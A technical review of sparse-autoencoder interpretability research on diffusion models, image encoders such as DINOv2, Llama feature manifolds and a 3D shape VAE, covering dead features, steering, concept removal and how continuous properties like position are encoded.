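Yeung and colleagues trained ReSAE, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that learns from residuals, on one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using six of the 50 denoising steps. ReSAE had 3,840 features, with an average of 50 active for each position's history. For 64% of the features, at least three-fifths of the effect fell on a single change between sampled steps, compared with 4% in an SAE trained on the joined activations. Training on residuals encourages this pattern, so the result is not independent evidence that the features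 track real changes.

A better test changed the prompt during generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points. A classifier then had to identify that point from the change in the features. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table also includes separate SAEs trained on the residuals at each step, and one ordinary SAE shared by all steps.

| | ReSAE | SAE on joined activations | Separate SAEs per step | Shared SAE |
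|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all features | 45% | 31% | 63% | 35% |
| Accuracy, best five features | 40% | 33% | 42% | 32% |
| Variance explained, activations | 47% | 58% | 44% | 53% |
| Variance explained, residuals | 31% | 18% | 33% | 20% |

The separate SAEs did best with all features because each of their features belongs to one step, so the step can be identified from which features changed. ReSAE and the other two designs have features that span all the steps. ReSAE did better than those two but explained less of the original activations.

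The classifier might have relied on the size of the change, since switching the prompt early alters the image more. When Yeung and colleagues removed this cue, the classifier's accuracy rose to 54% with ReSAE but fell to 27% with the SAE on joined activations. A classifier using the activations directly reached 60%, so ReSAE kept most of the information about timing.

Yeung and colleagues also compared ReSAE with an SAE modelled on TIDE on a diffusion transformer, using three possible switching points. ReSAE identified the right point in 62% of cases with five features and 80% with all features, while the TIDE-style SAE did so in 54% and 51%. The two performed equally well with five features when the size of the change was removed. On Stable Diffusion, ReSAE steered images about as well as the other designs, so better timing did not clearly improve control. Yeung and colleagues leave open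 what the features mean and whether they cause the changes they mark.

TIDE and ReSAE were developed on still images. In a video generator, an activation would depend on the frame as well as the denoising step, so an SAE would have to separate their effects.

### Dead features in diffusion transformers

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on Flux, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters, and over 99% of the features died. The SAEs could still explain more than 60% of the variance, because most of the variance in Flux's activations lies along a few dozen directions. An SAE can greatly reduce its error by covering just those directions.

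Shabalin and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to below 30% by rescaling the activations so that every direction had the same variance. They describe the original imbalance in variance as unusual for a text model. The difference from language models therefore starts in the generator's activations, but rescaling them removes much of its effect.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a vision-language model, scored the SAE features and Flux's neurons by describing what the strongest examples of each had in common and then judging whether other images matched the description. SAE features generally scored higher than neurons, although a few neurons scored very high. ITDA, a method that needs less compute and builds its dictionary from actual activations, scored about as well as the SAE. On inspection, ITDA's features were mostly colours, textures and regions, while the SAE had more features for objects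 such as hats and faces, a difference the score did not capture.

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied dead features more systematically. They trained 150 SAEs with 18,432 features each, using five layers in each of two one-step transformers (SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt), three types of SAE, and five ways of preparing the input or starting the training. One TopK SAE on an early layer of Nitro explained 99.97% of the variance, but only 1.5% of its features had been active recently in training.

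Starting the SAE's offset at the average activation helped in every comparison. For a ReLU SAE in the middle layer of SANA-Sprint, the number of features that fired on at least 64 of 10,000 test images rose from 3,661 to 15,754. TopK SAEs gained less because they already used most of their features. Explained variance alone is therefore a poor guide to how many features an SAE offers for inspection or steering.

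### Steering with a single feature

Shabalin and colleagues found that steering with Flux features often had the expected effect, but only when the prompt was already related to the feature. A feature for anime style changed the image for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". They suspect that features in later layers have little effect unless earlier layers have produced something for them to work on. Steering at every step caused visible flaws, so they steered only the first five of seven steps. Subtracting features could remove only small details.

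Xu and colleagues tested steering on a larger scale. Their method, D-Scope, finds a feature from a text request such as "red dress". For each feature, it collects the 64 image patches that activate the feature most strongly, one per image, and averages their SigLIP 2 vectors. Like CLIP, SigLIP 2 can compare images with text. Direct retrieval picks the feature whose average is closest to the vector for "red dress". This may be a feature for dresses in general. Contrastive retrieval first subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress", so the search favours features for red. D-Scope then adds the chosen feature's direction to the activations in the part of the image that shows the dress.

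The benchmark pairs each of 100 changes with ten starting prompts, for 1,000 cases. Half of the prompts don't specify the property being changed, and the other half specify a conflicting one, such as a green dress. Xu and colleagues used SigLIP 2 to measure how much closer each edit brought the target area to the request. They compared the features with two methods that have more information. One regenerates the image from a prompt that includes the change. The other steers with the average difference between the activations for the original and changed prompts. The table gives the gain in similarity, multiplied by 1,000. SANA, the multi-step model from which SANA-Sprint derives, uses the SAEs trained on SANA-Sprint.

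| Method | SANA-Sprint | Nitro | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, direct retrieval (average SAE) | 21.8 | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| One feature, contrastive retrieval (average SAE) | 30.6 | 19.9 | 28.4 |
| One feature, contrastive retrieval (best SAE) | 33.4 | 22.6 | 30.0 |
| Activation difference | 38.8 | 29.0 | 34.8 |
| Changed prompt | 37.9 | 36.4 | 39.3 |

With the best SAE, one feature achieved 78% to 86% of the gain from the activation difference. However, the researchers tried ten strengths for each case and kept the highest-scoring one. Even a useless direction would tend to show some gain under this rule, and the benchmark didn't include random features to measure how much. The researchers also used SigLIP 2 to choose the feature and strength and to score the result, so some edits may score higher with SigLIP 2 than they would with human viewers.

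The advantage of contrastive over direct retrieval is more convincing, because both had the same ten attempts. It held for all 15 SAEs on all three models. But contrastive retrieval did not consistently reduce unwanted changes outside the target area, and on SANA it increased them for every SAE. Xu and colleagues suggest that a feature's strongest examples show what activates it, while its side effects depend on what its direction adds to the model. This distinction may also explain why interpretable features in LLaVA's image encoder were often hard to steer.

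Colours and textures were relatively easy to change, but changes of state or shape, such as opening an umbrella, were difficult. The method adds the same direction to every patch of the object, which works better for changing colour than for rearranging parts.

### Detecting nudity with one feature

Xu and colleagues used human judgement in a separate test of whether one feature can detect nudity in generated images. They generated 200 images, and people labelled them by what they showed, since images do not always follow their prompts. After setting aside five uncertain images, the researchers used 77 to choose the feature that best separated nude from non-nude images, then tested it on the other 118. The test images came from different scenes and included deliberately confusing cases, such as swimwear and bare limbs.

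The feature reached an AUROC of 0.980, much better than the single features that Smith and colleagues tried for detecting harmful requests to a chat model, but nudity is more visible and uniform than harmful intent. Xu and colleagues did not train a linear probe on the same images, so the test does not show whether the SAE offers any advantage over a simpler detector.

### Removing a concept

The best-known SAE method for making a diffusion model unlearn a concept is SAeUron, which Bartosz Cywiński and Kamil Deja introduced in 2025. It trains one SAE across all the denoising steps and selects features that are much more active for the unwanted concept than for other concepts. It then suppresses these features during generation, leaving the generator's weights unchanged.

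Xu and colleagues adapted this approach to their general-purpose SAEs, using only one feature for each of ten artistic styles. When the feature's activation exceeds its average across the styles, their method multiplies it by a negative number, which pushes the image away from the style. They then use a classifier to check whether the style is still present.

| Result | SANA-Sprint | Nitro |
|---|---|---|
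| Target style no longer recognised | 53.8% | 44.0% |
| Same, after suppressing another style's feature | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Other styles still recognised | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Objects still recognised | 92.5% | 97.0% |

The very low figures for the wrong feature show that the effect is specific to the chosen feature. For each model, these results come from the SAE that best removed the target style while keeping recognition of other styles and objects above 90% on average. Xu and colleagues chose these SAEs using the same images they report results for, so the figures may be slightly optimistic. One SAE on SANA-Sprint removed the target style in 89.0% of images, but recognition of other styles fell to 52.6%.

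Removal rates also varied widely between styles. On SANA-Sprint, the method removed the mosaic, pencil drawing and Van Gogh styles in every image, but neon lines in only 2.5%. On Nitro, it removed neon lines in 90% of images and mosaic in 32.5%. Even when the classifier no longer detected a style, traces such as brushwork or mosaic tiles sometimes remained visible.

This is a limited test of SAeUron because Xu and colleagues used different generators and only one feature per style. It also does not test whether someone could recover a removed style by rewording the prompt. Kim and Ghadiyaram's *Concept Steerers* (2025) comes closer to testing this. According to Shabalin and colleagues, its method controlled images under adversarial attacks at least as well as methods without steering. But its SAEs are in the text encoder, so the method changes the instructions that reach the generator and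 reveals little about the features the generator uses to build the image.

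## Can sparse features capture continuous properties such as position and angle?

An SAE can reconstruct a continuous property, but it usually spreads the property over several features, none of which represents it alone. Each feature has one fixed direction and a strength that is zero or positive. This suits a concept that is absent from most inputs, such as a flag. It also suits a property that varies along a straight line, such as brightness, because the strength can rise with the amount. It suits edge angles less well, because one angle is not a larger amount than another, and an edge rotated far enough returns to its starting angle. A network may therefore place the angles on a closed curve, but strengthening one feature moves an activation along a straight line, which soon leaves the curve.

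Researchers call a curved, continuous set of points a manifold. InceptionV1's curve detectors divide one up by orientation. Position raises a similar problem in image encoders and in a 3D reconstruction model, where some features activate in stripes.

### Two ways to encode a circle

Suppose a network represents an angle $\theta$ as the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ on a circle of radius 1. Four features pointing along $+x$, $-x$, $+y$ and $-y$ can reproduce every point exactly, with at most two active at a time. At 30°, the $+x$ feature has a strength of 0.87 and the $+y$ feature 0.5. These two strengths together give the angle precisely, but each feature is active over half the circle, so neither represents a particular angle on its own.

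The alternative is tiling, in which the features point in evenly spaced directions and each covers a short arc. A feature for "edges at about 45°" is easier to name, but if only the nearest feature fires, the reconstruction is approximate. When that feature points $\varphi$ away from the activation, its best strength is $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. With $n$ features, $\varphi$ ranges evenly from $-\pi/n$ to $\pi/n$, and the mean squared error is

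$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right)$$

This is about 0.050 for 8 features and 0.013 for 16. Tiling can still have a lower sparsity penalty, because the penalty depends on the total strength. For the four-feature code, the total is $|\cos\theta|+|\sin\theta|$, which averages 1.27, while a single tile never needs a strength above 1. The last column of the table adds the error to the penalty, with $\lambda = 0.1$.

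| Code | Active at a time | Mean squared error | Mean total strength | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pm x$, $\pm y$ | 2 | 0 | 1.273 | 0.127 |
| 8 directions, nearest only | 1 | 0.050 | 0.974 | 0.147 |
| 16 directions, nearest only | 1 | 0.013 | 0.994 | 0.112 |
| 16 directions, nearest two | 2 | 0 | 1.013 | 0.101 |

A 16-tile code has a lower loss than the four-feature code whenever $\lambda$ is above about 0.046, even though its reconstruction is worse and its dictionary is four times as large. With 8 tiles, the threshold is about 0.17.

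The last row shows that tiling need not reduce accuracy. The strengths in an exact code must add up to at least 1, because directions of length 1 cannot otherwise sum to a vector of length 1. Two neighbouring directions come closer to this minimum than two perpendicular ones, so adding directions keeps lowering the penalty, though by less each time. A ReLU encoder can only approximate this code, but the penalty favours tiling there too.

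### When tiling uses up the dictionary

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked whether SAEs might tile common manifolds instead of learning rarer concepts. They first trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. The loss fell gradually as they enlarged the dictionary and levelled off only after dozens of features.

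They then treated the dictionary as a budget of $N$ features to divide among the concepts in the data. If each feature serves only one concept and different concepts occupy perpendicular directions, training amounts to minimising

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $p_i$ is how often concept $i$ occurs and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it when it has $n_i$ features. For a concept that is simply present or absent, the loss drops once, when it gets its first feature. For a manifold, the loss may keep falling as more features tile it.

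Michaud and colleagues assumed that the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept follows $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of features assigned to it. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts learned grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large learns only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features learned just 3 million concepts, even though only the most common concept was a manifold.

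Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the manifolds. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the measured $\beta$ was about 0.05, and the SAEs could use at least 10,000 features before the loss levelled off. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two features per dimension. The SAEs had probably learned one feature for each direction along each axis, equivalent to $\pm x$ and $\pm y$ in two dimensions. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic, because concepts in real networks vary in intensity.

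A likely reason is that a ReLU feature needs a threshold to confine it to a short arc, and the width of that arc then depends on a point's distance from the origin. With a threshold of 0.45, a feature fires within 26° of its direction for a point at distance 0.5, but within 77° at distance 2. JumpReLU SAEs, which also use thresholds, levelled off in the same way. TopK SAEs instead keep only the largest activations, so the result may not apply to them.

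The evidence from real networks is indirect. Michaud and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often features in Gemma 2 fired. These frequencies fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 to −0.74. But their formula gives a slope of $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling directly, since features that tile a manifold finely should have neighbours pointing in almost the same direction. Few features in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had such neighbours, but a meaningful fraction of the 7,680 features in an SAE for InceptionV1 did, which is the study's only evidence from vision. These could be duplicates, because the InceptionV1 SAE's penalty is the same for one feature at full strength as for two identical features at half strength. The Gemma SAEs are JumpReLU SAEs, whose penalty increases with each active feature and so discourages duplicates.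 The difference may therefore come from the SAEs rather than the images. The study leaves open whether real SAEs waste features on manifolds.

### Fragmented manifolds in a language model

Language models contain manifolds too. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) took sentences that differed in a single value, such as the temperature in "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and ran them through Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 19, the activations for days of the week formed a circle and those for years formed a helix. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so these shapes affect its output.

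Bhalla and colleagues say an SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of features reconstructs the whole manifold, as $\pm x$ and $\pm y$ do for the circle. If separate features cover different stretches of it with little overlap, the SAE has shattered the manifold. Dilution is their term for a mixture of the two, in which many overlapping features fire and no small group reconstructs the whole manifold.

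Bhalla and colleagues first tested TopK SAEs on artificial data built from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was a sum of points from four manifolds. With 512 features, the SAEs shattered the manifolds at low $k$, captured them best at a moderate $k$, and diluted them at high $k$. They put the best value near 4, which is surprisingly low because the manifolds span 2.6 dimensions on average, so reconstructing four of them exactly takes about ten active features. Another of their measures, which groups features by how they fire together, gave the clearest results at a $k$ of about 8 to 16.

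On Llama, they trained five types of SAE (standard ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) with 32,768 or 65,536 features. For each manifold, they selected features one at a time, each time taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold spans, which they interpret as dilution. Comparing features with dimensions is a somewhat strict test, because a circle around the origin spans two dimensions but needs at least three non-negative features. Still, the individual features look like fragments of the manifold. On the manifold of calendar years, many SAEs had some features that followed the last digit, firing once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

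Different SAEs learned different features, but the points of a given manifold were arranged in largely the same way across SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this could explain why SAEs trained from different starting points learn different dictionaries, since many different sets of features can cover the same curve. It could also explain why steering with a single feature often works poorly, since strengthening a feature that covers only part of the curve pushes the activation off the curve.

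If the meaning lies in groups of features, researchers need a way to find the groups. Grouping features by similar direction works poorly, because features for distant parts of a curve may point in unrelated directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used an Ising model, from statistical physics, to estimate how strongly each pair of features fires together or excludes each other, given the activity of the other features. It separated features for colours, days and temperature, though the test used only three features for each. Applied to a whole SAE, it recovered several known manifolds and found a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of grouping unreliable, because many features respond to more than one thing.

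These results all come from language or artificial data. They show that fragmentation can occur without images, but not whether it is worse in vision models.

### Position and task features in DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence from vision in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They trained a BatchTopK SAE with 32,000 features on the base-sized DINOv2 with registers, using 1.4 million images. To make the dictionary more reproducible, they required each feature direction to be a weighted average of real activations. The SAE explained over 88% of the variance with only eight active features per token (an L0 of 8), while the ReLU SAEs for CLIP needed hundreds. The encoders and SAEs differ in several ways, but the result shows that a high L0 is not inevitable for image encoders.

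Fel and colleagues used linear models trained on DINOv2's output to find out which features matter for classification, segmentation and depth estimation. They scored each feature by multiplying its average strength by how well its direction matches the linear model's weights. Classification drew on a wide range of features, while the other two tasks relied on smaller groups with more similar directions. The top 50 features for segmentation all fired along the outlines of objects. The main depth features responded to perspective lines, shadows or changes in fine texture. The researchers told these features apart by removing the cues from the images.

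For several ImageNet classes, including rabbits, one of the three most important features was an "elsewhere" feature, which fires across the image except on the animal and stops firing if the animal is removed. A heatmap of such a feature would wrongly suggest that the classifier relies on the background. The importance scores describe how the linear models use DINOv2's features, not how DINOv2's own layers use them.

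Three features fired across the whole dataset, indicating whether a token was towards the left, right or bottom of the image. Position is present in every input because every patch has one, so a strict limit on the number of active features is poorly suited to representing it, whatever shape that representation takes.

DINOv2 itself also changes how it represents position across layers, as Fel and colleagues showed without using an SAE. Up to layer 8, a linear decoder could identify a patch's exact place in the grid almost perfectly. Accuracy then fell sharply, and by the final layers the position information lay on a two-dimensional sheet. The early layers resemble tiling, with a separate direction for each place, while the late ones resemble the $\pm x$, $\pm y$ code. The position features that an SAE finds may therefore depend on the layer.

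After Fel and colleagues removed position, the activations of patches within an image still varied smoothly across objects and regions. The dictionary also contained pairs of nearly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts, which work like $+x$ and $-x$ on a single axis. Overall, the directions were more closely aligned with each other than random ones would be. The researchers see this as a departure from the usual picture of concepts as nearly perpendicular directions, but part of the alignment may come from requiring every direction to be an average of real activations.

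### Are activations sums of mixtures?

To explain these patterns, Fel and colleagues propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It holds that an activation is a sum of a few mixtures, each made from its own group of landmark points, called archetypes:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S}\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

Here $S$ is the small set of groups in use and $a_{ij}$ is archetype $j$ in group $i$. A patch of a rabbit might combine one mixture for the kind of animal, one for position and one for depth. If the position group had archetypes for the left and right edges, a patch a quarter of the way from left to right would have a weight of 0.75 on the left archetype and 0.25 on the right. These weights must add up to 1, whereas feature strengths can grow without limit, so a concept is a bounded region instead of a direction.

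The main theoretical argument for the hypothesis is based on attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, and the layer adds these outputs together, producing the sum of mixtures that the hypothesis requires. However, the averaged vectors come from the current image, so the landmarks would differ between images, while the hypothesis needs a fixed set. DINOv2's training gives a reason to expect fixed landmarks, because it matches the model's outputs to two sets of 128,000 learned prototypes.

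Fel and colleagues also compared straight lines between tokens with paths that stepped through similar tokens. The straight lines quickly left the region where real activations lie, while the stepped paths stayed close to it. But a path through real tokens would stay close to the data under almost any geometry, and a straight line would also leave an ordinary curved manifold. The researchers describe their evidence as compatible with the hypothesis, not as proof.

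### SAEs built for other shapes

The concepts an SAE finds also depend on the shapes its encoder can pick out. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out which shapes suit each common type of SAE. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. TopK separates concepts by angle, but its fixed $k$ works best when all the concepts span the same number of dimensions.

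In tests on artificial clusters of points, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features had F1 scores of at most 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could separate from the rest, compared with 1 for a separable cluster. (F1 combines the share of a feature's firings that fall in the cluster with the share of the cluster on which it fires.) In another test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

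Hindupur and colleagues then designed SpaDE, an SAE whose features fire according to an activation's distance from learned points. The features' strengths must add up to 1, but the number of active features can vary. On DINOv2 activations from ten ImageNet classes, with 200 features, SpaDE's features matched single classes best, with perfect matches for four classes. These tests concern separate groups, not continuous properties such as angle, and Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that SpaDE is the best SAE for every purpose.

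Bhalla and colleagues identify a problem with this design when several properties occur together. Suppose a network adds a vector for one of ten positions to a vector for one of ten colours. An ordinary SAE can represent every combination with 20 features, by adding a position feature to a colour feature. An SAE that places points on the data needs 100 points, one for each combination. Under the Minkowski hypothesis, each property has its own group of archetypes, which avoids this problem. SpaDE also explained only about 62% of the variance on Llama, compared with at least 84% for the five standard types.

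The matching-pursuit SAE instead changes the encoder to pick features one at a time. For a point at 30° on the circle and eight evenly spaced feature directions, it first picks the closest feature, at 45°, with a strength of 0.97. Subtracting that feature's contribution leaves a remainder pointing towards −45°, so it next picks the feature at −45°, with a strength of 0.26, which makes the reconstruction exact. The first feature gives a rough angle and the second corrects it, but the angle is still spread over two features.

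*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that this SAE recovered hierarchical and nonlinear features that standard SAEs missed. The paper presents the design as a tool for studying such features, not as a better SAE in general, and cautions that choosing the best feature at each step may not give the best overall set. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found similar advantages in vision, but only in small experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

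### Steering along the curve

Researchers can also steer along a manifold without SAE features. A straight line across the circle from 0° to 180° passes through the centre, which represents no angle. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average activation for each value of a property and moved activations along it.

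They first compared steering along the curved path with steering along a straight line in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The model's answers moved through the days in order on the curved path, but often jumped between days that are not adjacent on the straight one. The table shows how far the answers strayed from the model's normal range, where lower is better.

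| Property | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Their vision test used a small network trained to predict the next frame of Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to climb out of a valley. Along the curve, the predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. Along the straight line, the car blurred or its position became ambiguous, and then it jumped to the end point. Wurgaft and colleagues also report that the network's "beliefs" about position follow the same curve, but they calculated these from the distances between its activations, so the match is partly a result of the method. The frames are better evidence, though they come from one small network in one simulated environment. The method also requires researchers to know the property in advance and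 to have examples across its range, while an SAE can suggest properties that nobody has labelled.

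## What did the first study of a 3D model find?

In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a model that compresses and reconstructs 3D objects. They believe it is the first use of the method on 3D data. They report that most of the features concern position, and that these mostly fire in one or more separate bands rather than growing steadily stronger from one side of an object to the other. Their edits show that the features affect where parts of an object appear. They conclude that the model stores position as a set of on-or-off states, but a continuous code could produce the same bands, and they did not run the controls needed to distinguish between the two.

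### From a surface to vectors and back

The model is Dora-VAE, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dora*, trained on about 400,000 3D objects. It compresses the shape of an object into a set of short vectors, called latents, and reconstructs the shape from them. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *3DShape2VecSet*, introduced the basic design, which Dora-VAE follows in five steps:

1. A program places 32,768 points on the object's surface, up to half of them along sharp edges.
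2. It selects a smaller set of widely spaced points, one for each latent.
3. The encoder turns the coordinates of every point into a longer vector, called a positional embedding. Each selected point then collects information from the full set through attention.
4. For each selected point, the encoder computes 64 averages and 64 variances and draws 64 random numbers from those distributions. These numbers are the latent.
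5. For any location in space, the decoder uses the latents to predict occupancy, which is 1 inside the object and 0 outside. Predictions for every location make up the occupancy field, and the surface lies where they change from 0 to 1.

In the last step, the decoder takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the latents. The weight of latent $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

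where $s_i$ measures how well the latent matches the location. Only a fraction of the latents matter for any one place. For a model of this type, *Unleashing Vecset Diffusion Model for Fast Shape Generation* (2025) reports that decoding each small region from 512 of the 3,072 latents gives a similar result to using them all.

The decoder receives the latents as an unordered set, without the coordinates of the points they came from. Zhang and colleagues left out the coordinates so that the network could learn its own way of encoding position. Each latent must therefore carry its own position, or the decoder could not tell which part of space it describes. *LATTICE* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that such a latent correlates strongly with the region around its starting point.

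Creating new shapes with Dora-VAE requires a separate diffusion model, which turns noise into latents that the VAE's decoder then turns into a surface. Chen and colleagues trained one that makes a 3D object from a single picture. Lai and colleagues list CLAY, Hunyuan3D 2.0 and TripoSG among the generators that build on the same design. Miao and colleagues call Dora-VAE's reconstruction "diffusion-based", but its decoder uses attention and does no denoising. They took their latents from existing objects, so their study does not cover what happens inside a 3D generator.

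The researchers trained the SAE on the VAE's compressed code instead of an inner layer, as others have done with audio autoencoders. They computed 4,096 latents for each of 53,000 objects from Objaverse-XL, a large public collection, which gave 217 million latents of 64 numbers each. They used a BatchTopK SAE with 512 features and an L0 of 8, and trained it for ten passes, resampling the VAE's random noise each time. Training took two hours on one GPU.

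Chen and colleagues trained Dora-VAE with 256 to 1,280 latents per object, but Miao and colleagues used more than three times that maximum. The design accepts any number, but with so many latents, neighbouring ones can probably compensate for a change in one of them.

### Bands, smooth surfaces and edges

Because each latent starts from a point on the surface, Miao and colleagues could see where a feature fires by colouring an object's points by the feature's strength. Most features formed stripes along a single axis. Some covered one region, and others covered several regions at intervals.

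In the SAE, a strong feature indicates that the point lies within a certain region. This surprised Miao and colleagues, because points are spread fairly evenly through space, and three features whose strengths rose along the x, y and z axes could in principle give a latent's position. They compare the SAE's features to writing position in binary, where each digit is 1 over some ranges and 0 over others. They also say that the features fire reliably in the right regions and rarely elsewhere, but they give no figures.

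The paper's appendix shows 18 features, which the researchers say they selected at random, and gives their own impression of each.

| Label | Features |
|---|---|
| Position along the z axis | 6 |
| Position along the x axis | 2 |
| Position along the y axis | 1 |
| Smoothness of a surface facing a certain way | 4 |
| Edges | 2 |
| Unknown | 3 |

Half of the 18 sampled features concern position. The sample is too small to confirm or contradict the claim that most features are positional, since the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. The researchers could not identify a meaning for one in six of the 18.

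None of the 18 stands for a kind of object, such as a chair, or for a part, such as a wheel. This may be because Dora-VAE, unlike CLIP, learned without captions. It only had to reproduce surfaces, and a network can reproduce a chair leg without recognising it as one. The SAE's location may matter too, because information about the kind of object might exist in the inner layers of the encoder or decoder but not in the compressed code.

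Architecture probably explains why so many of the dictionary's features encode position. Exact position fades in DINOv2's later layers, but Dora-VAE has to keep it because its decoder has no other way to place a latent. An SAE trained on latents like these will use many of its features for position, leaving fewer to represent what is there.

### Moving part of a scene

Nearby points share much of their input, so features for position might merely reflect that overlap, without the decoder using them. To check, Miao and colleagues edited the latents and decoded the result. In the notation used for SAEs above, they changed each latent $x_i$ to

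$$x_i' = x_i - t\,z_{ij}\,d_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the strength of feature $j$ on that latent, $d_j$ is its direction and $t$ is the share they removed. Like the edit used on language models, this keeps the part of the latent that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Their main example is feature 313, which fires mostly on points near the positive end of the z axis. As they removed it, the parts of the scene at that end disappeared and new shapes appeared nearer the centre. The new shapes emerged in their final position rather than sliding there, and became more complete as $t$ increased. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign that the feature represents a region rather than a point on a continuous scale.

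The effect on displaced shapes depended on their surroundings. A corner of a bench merged with a lower part of the same bench. Shapes that should have appeared at the edges of a tree and a bush did not, perhaps because the latents there also encode empty space. When a section of the bush lost its latents, the remaining ones filled the gap fairly accurately. Miao and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, which they say also explains why ablating some features had little or no effect.

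In a second experiment, they removed feature 363 wherever it was active and added feature 426 at the same strength. Both features fire in bands along the y axis, but in different places. The shapes in the first band moved to the second and kept their form. For example, a cobblestone path ended up higher in the scene but was still recognisably a path.

The swap is better evidence than the ablation because it predicts where the shapes should end up, and the ablation does not. But the paper shows only selected examples and does not report how often a swap works. It also does not compare these edits with equally large changes in random directions. A random change would be unlikely to lift a path intact to a chosen height, but it might well make parts of a scene vanish and reappear.

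### The shape of the error curves

Miao and colleagues ran 848,000 ablations, 16 for each object, to test on a larger scale whether the features act like switches. In each one, they removed a feature in steps of 5% and measured the mean squared error of the reconstruction at each of the 21 settings from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$. They call the total increase in error the feature's impact on that object. To compare the error curves, they rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1.

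As more was removed, error typically changed little at first, then rose rapidly, then changed little again. This gave an S-shaped curve rather than the straight line that proportional growth would produce. The S-shape was clearer for ablations with a higher impact, because their intermediate errors clustered closer to the starting and final values and their steepest step stood out more from the others.

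Miao and colleagues also recorded the transition point, the value of $t$ at which half of the increase in error has occurred. For high-impact ablations, these points formed a single peak around $t = 0.5$. For low-impact ablations, they formed two peaks, one earlier and one later, at roughly equal distances from the centre. The two peaks came from different features, as each feature alone had a single peak, early for some and late for others.

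The ablations sampled the dictionary unevenly. Miao and colleagues favoured features that were active on many of an object's latents. Only 150 of the 512 features had 500 or more ablations, and 59 of those had at least 6,000 each, accounting for over 40% of all ablations. The curves therefore describe the most widespread features best.

### The argument for discrete states

The measurements end with the curves and the transition points. To explain them, Miao and colleagues turn to how the VAE learns. They write a latent as a sum of feature directions multiplied by their strengths, $x = \sum_j z_j d_j$, and ask how it changes when training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$. By the product rule,

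$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta} = \sum_j \left( \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial \theta}\, d_j + z_j\, \frac{\partial d_j}{\partial \theta} \right)$$

The first term changes how strongly a feature fires, and the second changes its direction, which determines what the feature means. The second term is multiplied by the strength $z_j$, so a point on an object where the feature has a strength of 4 has eight times as much influence on the direction as a point where it has a strength of 0.5.

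Miao and colleagues suspect that a feature that begins as a continuous measure of height gradually specialises in the highest points and ends up representing a region. The highest points would activate it most and so have the most influence on its direction. At lower points, other features would be stronger and account for more of the update. The researchers also considered interference from superposition, but doubted that it was the whole explanation, because networks tend to superimpose features that are rare and unimportant, and position is neither.

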